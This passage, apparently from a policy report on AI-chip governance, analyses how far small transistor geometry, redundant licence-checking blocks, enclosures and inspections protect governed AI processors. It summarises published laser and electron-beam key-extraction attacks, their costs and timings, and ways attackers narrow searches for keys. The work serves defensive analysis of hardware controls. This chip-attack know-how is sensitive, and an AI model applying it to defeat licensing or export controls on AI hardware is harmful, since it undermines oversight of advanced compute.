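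Outsiders have made some progress too. In May 2026, about half a year after Intel began volume production, the analysis firm TechInsights published *Intel Panther Lake 18A (16th Gen Ultra X7 358H) Transistor Characterization*, with electrical measurements of single transistors from a commercial 18A chip. Backside power did not keep an outside laboratory from reaching the transistors for long, but measuring how a transistor behaves is much easier than reading what a running chip has stored. Security researchers are also interested in reading stored data. In October 2024 Asadizanjani, in *Electron Beam Probing (EBP)*, called the method "the new sheriff in town" for analysing the security of chips with backside power.

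On a chip without backside power, engineers can look almost anywhere while it runs, without cutting into the circuit. Once they have thinned the silicon, they can scan a laser over one block, move to another and come back the next day. On a chip with backside power, they first have to choose a small area using heat, X-rays or software, and reading a signal there usually requires cutting a hole.

This is a bigger loss for an attacker than for a foundry. The published laser attacks imaged many registers at once, which also let the attackers search for a key without knowing where it was. Unmodified, those attacks should fail on A16. An attacker would need an electron-beam prober, a way to expose the right wires while keeping the chip running, and a good idea of where the key is before exposing any wires.

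## What a foundry's engineers have that an attacker lacks

An attacker can rent the same kind of microscope a foundry uses, but the foundry's engineers also have the chip's layout, its test programs and the authority to switch off its protections. Security researchers have overcome most of these disadvantages in a few days on programmable chips, whose buyers load their own circuit designs, but such chips are unusually convenient to attack. Nobody appears to have published an attack that uses failure-analysis tools to read a secret from an AI processor, or from any chip newer than 14 nm.

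### What each advantage is worth

Of the things a foundry's engineers have, the laser microscope is the easiest for an attacker to match. A professional one costs $500,000 to $1 million, but Krachenfels, Dietz and colleagues read a key from a 20 nm programmable chip with a cheaper laser station they had adapted (*Evaluation of Low-Cost Thermal Laser Stimulation for Data Extraction and Key Readout*, 2020). *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues, 2021) puts the cost of such a setup at around $100,000. Ross Anderson writes in his textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* that anyone can now rent the equipment and buy the software for reconstructing circuits, but that skilled reverse engineers are harder to find.

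A foundry's engineers have the chip's layout, which is more valuable than the failure analysis machine. AMD's method of picking out single signals at 7 nm would not work without the layout. In the 2020 work on laser snapshots, Krachenfels and colleagues estimated that an attack would cost hundreds of dollars if the attacker knew where the key was and thousands if not.

But outsiders have attacked chips without having the layout. Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues (2017), in *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*, attacked a commercial 28 nm programmable chip without knowing how its decryption hardware worked. They recovered the confidential design data the chip had decrypted, and estimated that an attacker would need less than 10 working days to analyse the relevant circuits. A year later, Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues, in *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation*, took about seven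 hours to find the memory holding a 256-bit key in a 20 nm programmable chip and work out which cell stored which bit.

Both teams had help that the buyer of an AI processor would not get. Manufacturers of programmable chips give their customers design software and documents, which Lohrke and colleagues used to work out roughly where the key had to be.

In *Modulation to the Rescue*, Saß, Seifert and colleagues (2023) narrowed the search on a chip that does not come with such software. They studied Intel's H610, a chipset that contains the circuits the computer's security depends on. It has 12 separate power supplies, and they could see which parts of the chip a supply fed by varying that supply alone. This reduced the area to search by about 90% to 98%, depending on the supply, but they did not extract a secret.

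The team estimated that testing every square micrometre of the chip with a laser, at a tenth of a second each, would take 111 days, or 2 to 11 days after the reduction. On a die the size of the H100, the full search would take about two and a half years and the reduced one between three weeks and three months. But the team had to build a special circuit board to control the supplies separately, and an AI processor might not divide its supplies in a way that narrows the search as much.

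A foundry's engineers can also make the circuit they are studying repeat the same operation millions of times. The holder of an AI chip can do this with ordinary programs, but a security circuit can limit how often it runs. The 20 nm chip that Lohrke and colleagues attacked can count how often someone restarts it and erase its key after too many attempts. This stops attacks that average many runs, but it did not stop theirs, which needed only one scan and worked while the chip's main power was off.

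Spare chips help both a foundry's engineers and an attacker. The engineers can ruin dozens while looking for a fault, but an attacker can usually buy a few, and what they learn from one applies to others of the same model because the layout is identical. Lohrke and colleagues estimated that an attacker who had practised on one chip could read the key from another in less than 15 minutes. At a rental price of $300 an hour, the seven hours of practice would cost $2,100 and each further key less than $75.

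In the 2021 study, Krachenfels and colleagues automated the analysis. They loaded hundreds of known keys into each practice chip, took an image each time and trained image-recognition software to predict the keys from the images. They did not have to specify where the key was or what a stored 1 looked like. With 100 images, the software found the approximate location of all 256 key bits in the 20 nm chip. The team expected the software to work on a second chip, but tested it only on new images of the same one.

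A governed AI chip could block this kind of practice. An attacker who buys a programmable chip chooses its key, so they can produce as many labelled examples as they like. If the maker of an AI chip sets the key at the factory and nobody can change it, every image of a given practice chip shows the same unknown key. The attacker could still train the software on registers whose contents they control, but would have to find the key's location some other way.

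### Protections that hinder their own maker

The maker's most powerful tool for reading a chip may be the scan chains built in for testing, which need no microscope. Small transistors would not hinder an attacker who gained access to them. Makers therefore lock the scan chains after testing, for example by blowing a fuse or requiring a password. According to *Tamper Resistance*, attackers have got past both kinds of lock on smaller security chips.

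Locks of this kind also hinder the people who installed them. At the November 2025 meeting on optical methods, participants discussed how to disable a chip's zero-trust firmware, which checks that the sender has permission before accepting any command, during failure analysis without compromising the system. According to Electronic Device Failure Analysis, they debated options including controlled ways to override the protections, changes to the circuit and closer cooperation between security and test teams.

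The published account of this debate is only a few sentences long and does not name a chip or report an investigation that failed because of security features. Lohrke and colleagues give a more specific example from Xilinx, which makes the 20 nm chip they attacked. Xilinx does not accept the chip as a return once a customer has permanently switched on its strictest authentication setting, presumably because Xilinx's engineers could not load their own test designs.

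If engineers with the layout and the signing keys have to plan how to get past their own firmware, an outsider with the same microscope but neither of those is in a much worse position. This protection does not depend on circuit size, so it would work as well on an old process as on a new one.

However, a controlled override gives attackers a new target. If one signing key unlocks every chip of a given model, whoever steals it gets the maker's access to all of them. A chip can reduce the damage by erasing its secrets before it unlocks. A chip with a licence check must also stay limited while unlocked, or its holder could leave it in test mode to avoid the check.

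William Lo of Nvidia opened the same meeting by calling on designers to plan for testing earlier and use layouts that are easier to probe. Such layouts would also help an attacker, so designers may want to avoid using them for security circuits.

### Recovering or stealing the layout

An attacker without the layout can try to reconstruct it by removing a chip's layers one at a time, photographing each with an electron microscope and tracing the wires. This destroys the chip, but the recovered layout applies to every other chip of the same design.

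*Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team from the equipment maker Varioscale and the defence contractor L3Harris did the first part of this work on entire 10 nm chips. The team worked from the back of the chip, so they could see the transistors early and tell the two types apart before removing the wiring. The paper also notes that the industry's roadmap lists removing layers across a full chip as a significant challenge, particularly at 10 nm and below.

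Tracing a whole AI processor would be an enormous job. *Tamper Resistance* gives a price of 30 cents per gate for reverse engineering in China, or $30,000 for a typical smart card with 100,000 gates. At that price, an H100 would cost $6 billion, assuming it has 20 billion gates with an average of four transistors each. The real figure would be far lower because most of the chip is copies of the same blocks. One of Petrie's licence-checking blocks, with up to 40,000 transistors, would cost up to about $3,000 at the same rate. The price per gate would be higher on a modern process, and the attacker would have to find the block first, but reconstructing it would clearly be much cheaper than reconstructing the chip.

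An attacker's reconstruction of a circuit may contain mistakes. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) reports that some cells with different functions look identical in a public set of electron-microscope images. The paper is about malicious circuits that inspectors might miss, but the same ambiguity would mislead an attacker. It also warns that better images might reveal the differences. Designers can use look-alike cells on purpose. Tan and colleagues list this technique, called camouflaging, as a defence against a chip's end user but not against its foundry.

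An attacker might also steal what they need. In March 2020 AMD said that someone had stolen test files for some of its graphics products, and in 2022 Nvidia confirmed that intruders had taken proprietary information. If the keys leak, an attacker needs neither the layout nor a microscope, and the size of the circuits makes no difference. According to *Tamper Resistance*, Edward Snowden reported that the British intelligence agency GCHQ had copied the keys of millions of phone SIM cards by breaking into the system that loaded them.

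### How much space a key takes up

A chip made on a small process can still store its key in large cells. In the 20 nm chip, a battery keeps the key in memory while the rest of the chip is off. Each bit of this memory measures about 2.8 by 3.1 micrometres, almost 100 times the area of the roughly 0.3 by 0.3 micrometres that Lohrke and colleagues had expected. They think the designers chose larger cells to make the memory more reliable and the battery last longer.

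The 2021 study also included a microcontroller made on a 180 nm process, which is about 15 years older than the 20 nm process. Its memory cells measure 2.5 by 1.9 micrometres, so a bit in the 20 nm chip takes up nearly twice as much area as one in the 180 nm chip. An attacker could not have used the process names to judge how hard either key was to read.

Lohrke and colleagues expected their equipment to work on cells down to about 2 micrometres across, or 600 nm with a silicon contact lens and 470 nm with a newer lens. If key cells shrink in proportion to the name of the node, the method should work down to the 5 nm node, although they warned that fin transistors might respond differently.

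Lohrke and colleagues' estimate may even be too cautious, because gates and wires in TSMC's 5 nm process are about half as far apart as in its 20 nm process, not a quarter. A key cell that shrank by half would still be about 1.4 micrometres wide. But the bits in TSMC's 2 nm test memory are only about 160 nm across, a third of the smallest size they thought they could read. Their estimates therefore suggest that this method can't read dense memory but may be able to read special key memory.

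AI processors usually have no battery to preserve a key, so their makers are more likely to burn the key into fuses. Intel's fuses have also shrunk more slowly than its ordinary memory cells. Intel engineers have described fuse cells of 1.37 square micrometres on a 32 nm process and 0.9 on a 14 nm one, while the company's ordinary memory cell shrank from about 0.17 to 0.05 over the same period.

Lohrke and colleagues expected fuses to react little to their laser, but did not know whether the circuits connected to the fuses would reveal the key. They cite an earlier report that an electron microscope can read fuses once someone has thinned the silicon. *Tamper Resistance* says that an attacker can also strip the chip and stain the fuses to make them visible, but that this is of limited interest if every chip has its own key, because it destroys the chip. It may still be worthwhile against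 a governed AI chip, because the attacker could use the key to sign false reports in that chip's name.

The chip has to copy the key into registers to use it, so an attacker can target the fuses, the wires or the registers, and needs to succeed at only one. Foundry engineers have a harder task in this respect, because they have to explain a given fault wherever it occurs on the chip.

### Published attacks and how far they lag

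*No Place to Hide* (Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues, 2016) describes what Tajik and colleagues call the first published attack with a laser probe, which used a trial circuit on a 60 nm programmable chip. The most recent work in the table, *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM* (2026), is a forensic study of crash data that investigators recovered from the memory of a badly damaged car airbag module.

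The lag in years runs from the start of volume production on the chip's process to the publication of the attack. The lag in nodes counts steps along the sequence 65, 40, 28, 20, 14, 10, 7, 5, 3 and 2 nm, with the 60 nm chips placed in the 65 nm generation. Start dates are approximate.

| Year and study | Chip and node | Method | Result | Newest node in production | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
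| 2016, Lohrke and colleagues | Programmable, 60 nm | Laser probing | Secret data read from a trial circuit | 14 nm | 10 years, 4 nodes |
| 2017, Tajik and colleagues | Programmable, 28 nm | Laser probing | Decrypted design data read | 10 nm | 6 years, 3 nodes |
| 2018, Lohrke and colleagues | Programmable, 20 nm | Laser heating | 256-bit key read | 7 nm | 4 years, 3 nodes |
| 2020, Krachenfels and colleagues | Programmable, 20 nm | Laser heating with cheaper equipment | Key read | 5 nm | 6 years, 4 nodes |
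| 2020, Krachenfels and colleagues | Programmable, 60 nm | Laser snapshots | Full key read, although split into random parts | 5 nm | 14 years, 7 nodes |
| 2021, Krachenfels and colleagues | Programmable, 20 and 60 nm; microcontroller, 180 nm | Laser heating and snapshots with image recognition | Test keys predicted without the layout | 5 nm | 7 years, 4 nodes (20 nm chip) |
| 2023, Saß and colleagues | Intel chipset, 14 nm | Laser snapshots and heat imaging | Functional blocks located, no secret read | 3 nm | 9 years, 4 nodes |
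| 2025, Mitard and colleagues | Programmable, 28 nm | Laser snapshots and radio waves | Secret bits read | 3 nm | 14 years, 6 nodes |
| 2026, *World-First SEM-based Recovery* | Memory in a car module, node not stated | Electron microscope | Crash data recovered | 2 nm | Unknown |

The lag was shortest in 2018, at four years. If it had stayed there, someone would have published a key from a 5 nm chip in 2024. Instead, 20 nm is still the newest process from which anyone in the table has read a key, and that process is now 12 years old. Tan and colleagues mention that researchers have read the contents of 14 nm memory, but this would shorten the lag by only one node.

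The laser attacks of 2017, 2018 and 2025 and the 2020 snapshots did not use the best available equipment. They all used light that could resolve only about 1 micrometre, and none used a silicon contact lens. So although this pattern is what we would expect if small circuits were protecting newer chips, we can infer little from these results about what the best optical probe could read from a 5 nm chip.

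The table also depends heavily on a few people. Each study in it from 2016 to 2025 was co-written by Jean-Pierre Seifert of the Technical University of Berlin, by Shahin Tajik, who worked there before moving to the United States, or by both. The lag may partly reflect which chips and microscopes one small research community had.

These researchers also had practical reasons to choose older chips. Mitard and colleagues picked their 28 nm chip for the laser experiment because its package exposes the back of the silicon and its circuit board gives direct access to the power supply. By then, 16 nm programmable chips had been on sale for about nine years and 7 nm ones for about five. Researchers may have tried these newer chips and failed, but a team demonstrating a new method did not need them.

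Smart cards, the products that attackers most often target, are made on old processes. In 2019 most used about 90 nm and the most advanced used about 65 nm, according to *Tamper Resistance*. Phone processors had reached 7 nm by then. A laboratory that tests smart cards for a living therefore has little reason to practise on newer chips.

Cost probably explains less of the lag for programmable chips, since the attack on the 20 nm chip took only seven hours of microscope time to develop. It matters more for AI processors, because an H100 costs about $30,000. A university team that ruined ten while learning to thin them would have spent $300,000, about the price of renting the microscope for 1,000 hours.

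Researchers also rarely publish their failures, but *Tamper Resistance* describes one. Anderson and his students put a lot of effort into attacking IBM's 4758 security module between 2000 and 2005, and never found a way to attack its hardware. Its protection came from a sealed enclosure that could sense tampering, not from small circuits. Nobody seems to have published a comparable account of failing to read a key from a chip at 7 nm or below.

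Secrecy could also hide successful attacks. Academic researchers usually delay publication only briefly. Lohrke and colleagues, for example, told Xilinx about their attack in December 2017 and published it in 2018. Commercial laboratories and intelligence agencies may never publish. *Tamper Resistance* mentions that manufacturers have given Anderson's team samples of their competitors' products to break. A company that paid a private laboratory for the same service could keep the result secret.

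## What small geometry adds when thousands of chips must be protected

A slow attack that usually fails can be good enough for someone who needs to unlock one AI chip, but someone who needs 10,000 has to repeat it, failures included, for every chip. Small circuits therefore protect a large stock of chips better than they protect a single chip, especially if unlocking each one takes many precise changes. They add almost no protection if all the chips depend on the same secret, because the attacker then has to succeed only once.

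### The cost of defeating many chips

The expected cost of defeating n chips is roughly

F + n·c/p

where F is the cost of learning the method, c is the cost of each attempt and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. An attacker who succeeds one time in four needs four attempts per working chip on average, so the model divides by p. F covers practice chips, reverse engineering and everything else that the attacker pays for only once. If a failed attempt ruins the chip, c includes the price of a new one.

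Suppose, for illustration, that F is $10 million and c is $35,000, with $30,000 for an H100 and $5,000 for laboratory work. These figures show how differently p affects small and large attacks.

| Chance of success per attempt | Cost of one chip | Cost of 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $10.0 million | $399 million |
| 50% | $10.1 million | $710 million |
| 10% | $10.4 million | $3.5 billion |
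| 1% | $13.5 million | $35 billion |

The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with $1 billion that wants at least 10,000 chips, so it can spend at most $100,000 on each. Given the figures above, it could afford that many only if more than about 35% of its attempts succeeded.

Small circuits can raise F, because the attacker needs better tools and more practice. They can also raise c by making the work slower and lower p by making mistakes more likely. An attacker who wants one chip is mainly affected by the increase in F.

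European smart card testers make the same distinction between developing an attack and repeating it. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives an attack points for difficulty in an "identification" phase, when somebody works out the method, and an "exploitation" phase, when a different attacker repeats it from written instructions. A step that takes several hours earns one point in the first phase and three in the second, so the rules give more weight to time the attacker must spend on every device. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) uses the same two phases for sealed enclosures.

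### When one success is enough

If one secret unlocks every chip, the attack costs F + c/p regardless of the number of chips, as in the table's one-chip column. Cutting the chance of success from 50% to 1% adds $3.4 million, or about $340 per chip for a stock of 10,000. ENISA gives no exploitation points when the first phase reveals a master key common to all devices.

A shared secret also gives the attacker more time. In one of ENISA's examples, a card holds only its own key, and the operator cancels that key within days of the card's loss, so an attack that takes a week is useless. But if the card holds a key for the whole system, even an attack that takes a year may be worthwhile.

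A chip designer can avoid this problem on the chip itself by giving each chip its own key or by storing only a public key. But the licensing authority still has a private key, and anyone who steals it can license every chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests requiring several parties to cooperate to use the key, and using different keys for different batches of chips. With ten equal batches, one stolen key would unlock a tenth of the chips.

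A backdoor inserted during manufacture would also reach every chip. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines existing countermeasures against such tampering and finds that none is sufficient by itself.

### Many edits on each chip

A designer can lower p by making the attacker change many parts of the same chip. If k independent edits must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability s, then

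p = sᵏ

The table gives the chance that a whole chip survives.

| Success rate per edit | 1 edit | 100 edits | 1,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |

A drop in the success rate per edit from 99.9% to 99% hardly matters to an attacker who needs only one edit. If 1,000 edits must all succeed on the same chip, however, the attacker needs about 2.7 chips per working processor at the higher rate and 23,000 at the lower one. At $30,000 per chip, the cost rises from about $82,000 to $700 million. A process only slightly harder to edit could therefore make a large attack unaffordable.

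If f is the failure rate per edit, p is approximately exp(−k·f). This has the same form as the yield formula, with failed edits in place of manufacturing defects, so an attacker loses most chips when the average chip has several failed edits.

Without published success rates for circuit edit, it is unclear which row of the table applies to a 5 nm or 3 nm chip.

### Petrie's security blocks

Petrie's design, with its thousands of licence-checking blocks, is meant to fall on the right-hand side of that table. The blocks in its main version hold no secret to read, so an invasive attacker has to alter them.

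Petrie bases the size of a block on a published signature-checking circuit with about 9,000 gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000. The random number generator can add as few as 70 transistors.

Making 10,000 edits would be expensive even if none failed. If each edit took an hour and ion-beam time cost $300 an hour, the edits would cost $3 million per chip, 30 times what Petrie's adversary can spend. If automation cut each edit to one minute, they would cost $50,000. With $30,000 for the chip, each attempt would cost $80,000, and the attacker would be within budget if at least 80% of chips survived. That would require that no more than about one edit in 45,000 fail. Small geometry would therefore matter most against an attacker who had already made editing fast and cheap.

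Ansari thinks a budget of 40,000 transistors "appears tight" once designers add circuits that detect voltage disturbances, and cryptography that doesn't leak information through its timing or power use. He gives no figures, but a rough count supports him. Holding a 128-bit random number in ordinary flip-flops, at about two dozen transistors each, takes another 3,000 transistors. That leaves roughly 1,000 for the usage counter, the useful operation and any defences, and Petrie wants several copies of the counter.

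The blocks could be larger, however. If each had 200,000 transistors, 10,000 of them would take up 2.5% of an H100 instead of 0.5%. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* guesses that AI developers might accept a 5% increase in cost to satisfy regulations. Some of the defences Ansari lists are also unnecessary in Petrie's main design, because a block that checks a signature with a public key has no secret to leak. Only the additional blocks that store secret keys would need them.

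Having many blocks would also make those secret keys expensive to read. Lohrke and colleagues estimated that reading one key on a 20 nm chip would take 15 minutes. At that rate, if 10,000 blocks each held a different key and the attacker had to read them one by one, each chip would take 2,500 hours and cost $750,000 at $300 an hour. An attacker who could capture many keys in one image would pay much less.

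### Where the redundancy arithmetic fails

The formula assumes that every edit must succeed. Petrie is inconsistent about this, writing in one place that an attacker must get around "every single security block" and in another that the majority would be enough. The distinction matters because an attacker with a 99% success rate per block would defeat about 9,900 of 10,000 blocks, far more than a majority, but would almost never defeat all of them.

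The effect of the remaining 100 security blocks depends on what they control. Suppose an H100's 144 processing blocks fill three quarters of the die and the security blocks are evenly spread. Each processing block then contains about 52 security blocks. If each edit has a 99% chance of success, all 52 would succeed in about 59% of the processing blocks. If the holder could switch off the other processing blocks, as Nvidia does with faulty ones, the chip might still run at a little over half its normal speed.

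But the other 2,500 security blocks would be in parts that the whole chip shares, such as the connections to memory. The chance of editing all of those successfully would be about one in 80 billion. A designer who relies on redundancy should therefore have plenty of security blocks control shared parts, where one failed edit would disable the whole chip.

Another assumption is that the attacker cannot correct mistakes. If failed edits do no harm and the operator can retry each one once, the success rate per edit rises from 99% to 99.99%, and the chance of completing 1,000 edits rises from 0.004% to 90%. The important number is therefore the share of edits that do permanent damage. Small geometry helps the defender by raising that share, because the neighbouring wires are so close.

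Failures may also not be independent. If an operator lines up the layout correctly on 99 chips out of 100, and every edit works on those chips but fails on the remaining one, the success rate is 99% per chip as well as per edit. Real failures probably lie between this extreme and full independence, so the formula probably exaggerates the protection.

A weakness common to all the blocks would be worse, because the attacker could avoid making thousands of edits. A chip might have a data path that bypasses every security block, so Petrie recommends checking the entire layout for one. A disturbance in the supply voltage could reach thousands of blocks at once, so he suggests that they run their checks at random times. One of his alternative designs records used licences in permanent memory. The blocks might share the circuit that supplies the high voltage for writing to that memory, and he acknowledges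 that an attacker might be able to disable it.

At a 99% success rate per edit, the chance of completing 1,000 edits is 0.004%. Even a 1% chance of an exploitable flaw in all the blocks would be over 200 times as large, and the flaw would affect every chip of that design. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several types of block, with different cryptography and physical layouts. This raises F, because the attacker has to learn a method for each type.

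### Sealed enclosures and tamper evidence

An enclosure can stop an attacker before any tool reaches the chip. The usual design has a fine conductive mesh in its walls and a circuit that monitors the mesh's electrical properties. If someone drills through the mesh, the circuit erases the secret keys. A battery keeps the circuit working when the chip is unplugged. The effectiveness of this protection depends on the mesh and the sensors, and hardly at all on the size of the chip's transistors.

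Some designs avoid the battery by calculating the key from tiny manufacturing variations in the mesh. Cutting the mesh changes those properties, so the chip can no longer recreate the key. However, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that whenever the chip recreates the key, it passes through wires and registers where laser probing might read it. Small geometry could make that probing harder, and the enclosure could also be shaped so that nobody can reach those registers without breaking the mesh.

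Erasing keys protects secrets, but it may not stop someone from using the processor. A designer could encrypt firmware that the chip needs, so that erasing the key makes the chip useless. But one employee who leaked the decrypted firmware could unlock every chip, which brings back the problem of the shared secret.

The chip could instead disable itself permanently. One proposal spreads thousands or millions of antifuses, connections that a high voltage makes permanent, throughout the processor. Repairing the chip would then require a huge number of successful edits, so small geometry and redundancy would reinforce each other as they do in Petrie's blocks.

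Physically destroying the chip would work at any process node. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, describes eight tests with explosives, some of them on an older Nvidia processor. About half of the tests clearly destroyed the chip, so the method would need more work, and putting it in a data centre would also raise safety problems.

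| Protection | What the attacker has to overcome | Does a smaller process help? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence-checking blocks | Thousands of edits inside the chip | Yes, if it makes edits fail more often |
| Enclosure that erases keys | The mesh and sensors | Only once the attacker is inside |
| Key calculated from the enclosure | The mesh, or the chip while it uses the key | Slightly, by making the key harder to read |
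| Antifuses that disable the chip | A huge number of repairs | Yes, if it makes repairs fail more often |
| Seals and inspections | The chance of being caught | No, and it slows inspection of the circuit |

AI chips are difficult to enclose because a sealed box has to let their heat out without letting tools in, and Nvidia's B200 can give off 1,200 watts. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) calculates that even 2 centimetres of solid copper would leave a 700-watt chip 42°C hotter than the outside of the enclosure. Other options include a sealed liquid loop and metal foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path for a tool. Baker and colleagues still list tamper-proof server enclosures among the problems that need research.

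The number of chips in an enclosure also changes the cost of an attack per chip. If opening an enclosure without triggering its defences costs $1 million, the attack adds $1 million to the cost of a chip in its own box, but only about $14,000 to the cost of each chip in a rack of 72. But an attacker who triggers the rack's defences could lose all 72 chips. Larger enclosures are probably faster to develop, but technicians cannot repair a faulty chip without opening them, so the operator might have to include spares.

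States can probably defeat the best enclosures, although Petrie and colleagues still considered this unclear in 2024. Whether a state could defeat thousands of them depends on the cost of each additional device, which is hard to estimate.

Tamper evidence works differently, because a larger attack is easier to detect. If a fraction a of the chips show signs of tampering and inspectors check r chips at random, the chance of finding at least one is

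1 − (1 − a)ʳ

If the attacker has altered 10% of the chips, checking 30 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 1% are altered, inspectors need to check about 300 for a 95% chance. Both figures assume inspectors recognise tampering when they see it. An edit through the back of a chip requires removing the lid and thinning the silicon, so inspectors may not need a microscope unless the attacker has repackaged the chip convincingly.

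Inspections do little against an attacker who does not mind being caught. In such a setting, which CNAS calls openly adversarial, the chip or its enclosure has to provide the protection.

### Ageing chips and improving tools

The spacing of a chip's wires never changes, but the tools for editing and probing the chip improve while it is in use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* assumes a working life of about three years, which may be too short, since Petrie plans for five years of licences.

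*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites Epoch AI research suggesting that a chip generation stops being useful for the most advanced AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. If successors arrive every two years, a generation remains useful for that work for roughly five to six years after its own launch. Its owners may keep it even longer for less demanding work.

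TSMC started volume production of its 5 nm process in 2020, its 3 nm process at the end of 2022 and its 2 nm process at the end of 2025, so a new node has arrived every two and a half to three years. At that rate, about one new node arrives during three years of a chip's use, and about two during six. For each new node, foundries need tools that can handle circuits at least as difficult as the chip's own.

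This comparison is too favorable to chips released late in the life of their process. If someone buys a Blackwell chip at the end of 2026 and uses it for five years, its 5 nm-class process will be 11 years old by then.

Redundancy increases the effect of better tools. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 edits, and 1% of edits fail with the tools available when the chip goes on sale. The table shows what happens if better tools repeatedly halve that failure rate.

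| Failure rate per edit | Chips that survive 1,000 edits | Chips that survive 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | Practically none |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | Practically none |
| 0.25% | 8% | Practically none |
| 0.125% | 29% | 0.0004% |

After the failure rate halves three times, an attack that was hopeless works on more than a quarter of chips. Because p depends on k·f, doubling the number of blocks cancels out one halving. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 of Petrie's blocks would use another 0.45% of an H100's transistors and compensate for more than three halvings. Adding blocks is therefore cheaper and more predictable than moving to a smaller process as a way to prepare for better tools, as long as the blocks share no weakness.

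F also falls over time. ENISA stops counting the effort of inventing a new type of attack once certification authorities decide the method is established. O'Gara and colleagues point out that replacing chips regularly, and fixing known flaws in each generation, forces attackers to start again. Attackers do have to find new logical flaws and map the new circuit, but they can use the same ion beam and much of the same skill on the next generation.

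One of Petrie's alternative blocks weakens with ordinary use. It contains no cryptographic circuit, only 10,000 secret bits that the licensing authority also knows, and each licence has to reveal 50 of them. About 100 licences, issued over roughly five years, would expose up to half of the bits. An observer who had recorded them would need to guess about 25 bits to forge a licence, which would take around a year at one guess per second. Petrie could choose these numbers because he knew how fast the secret would leak.

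A designer cannot calculate so easily how ion beams will improve, and has to choose the number of blocks long before the chip is retired. If leading firms started in 2027 and took the 18 months to four years that CNAS estimated for hardening their chips, the first products would arrive between 2028 and 2031. If those chips were used for five years, they would have to withstand the tools of 2033 to 2036.
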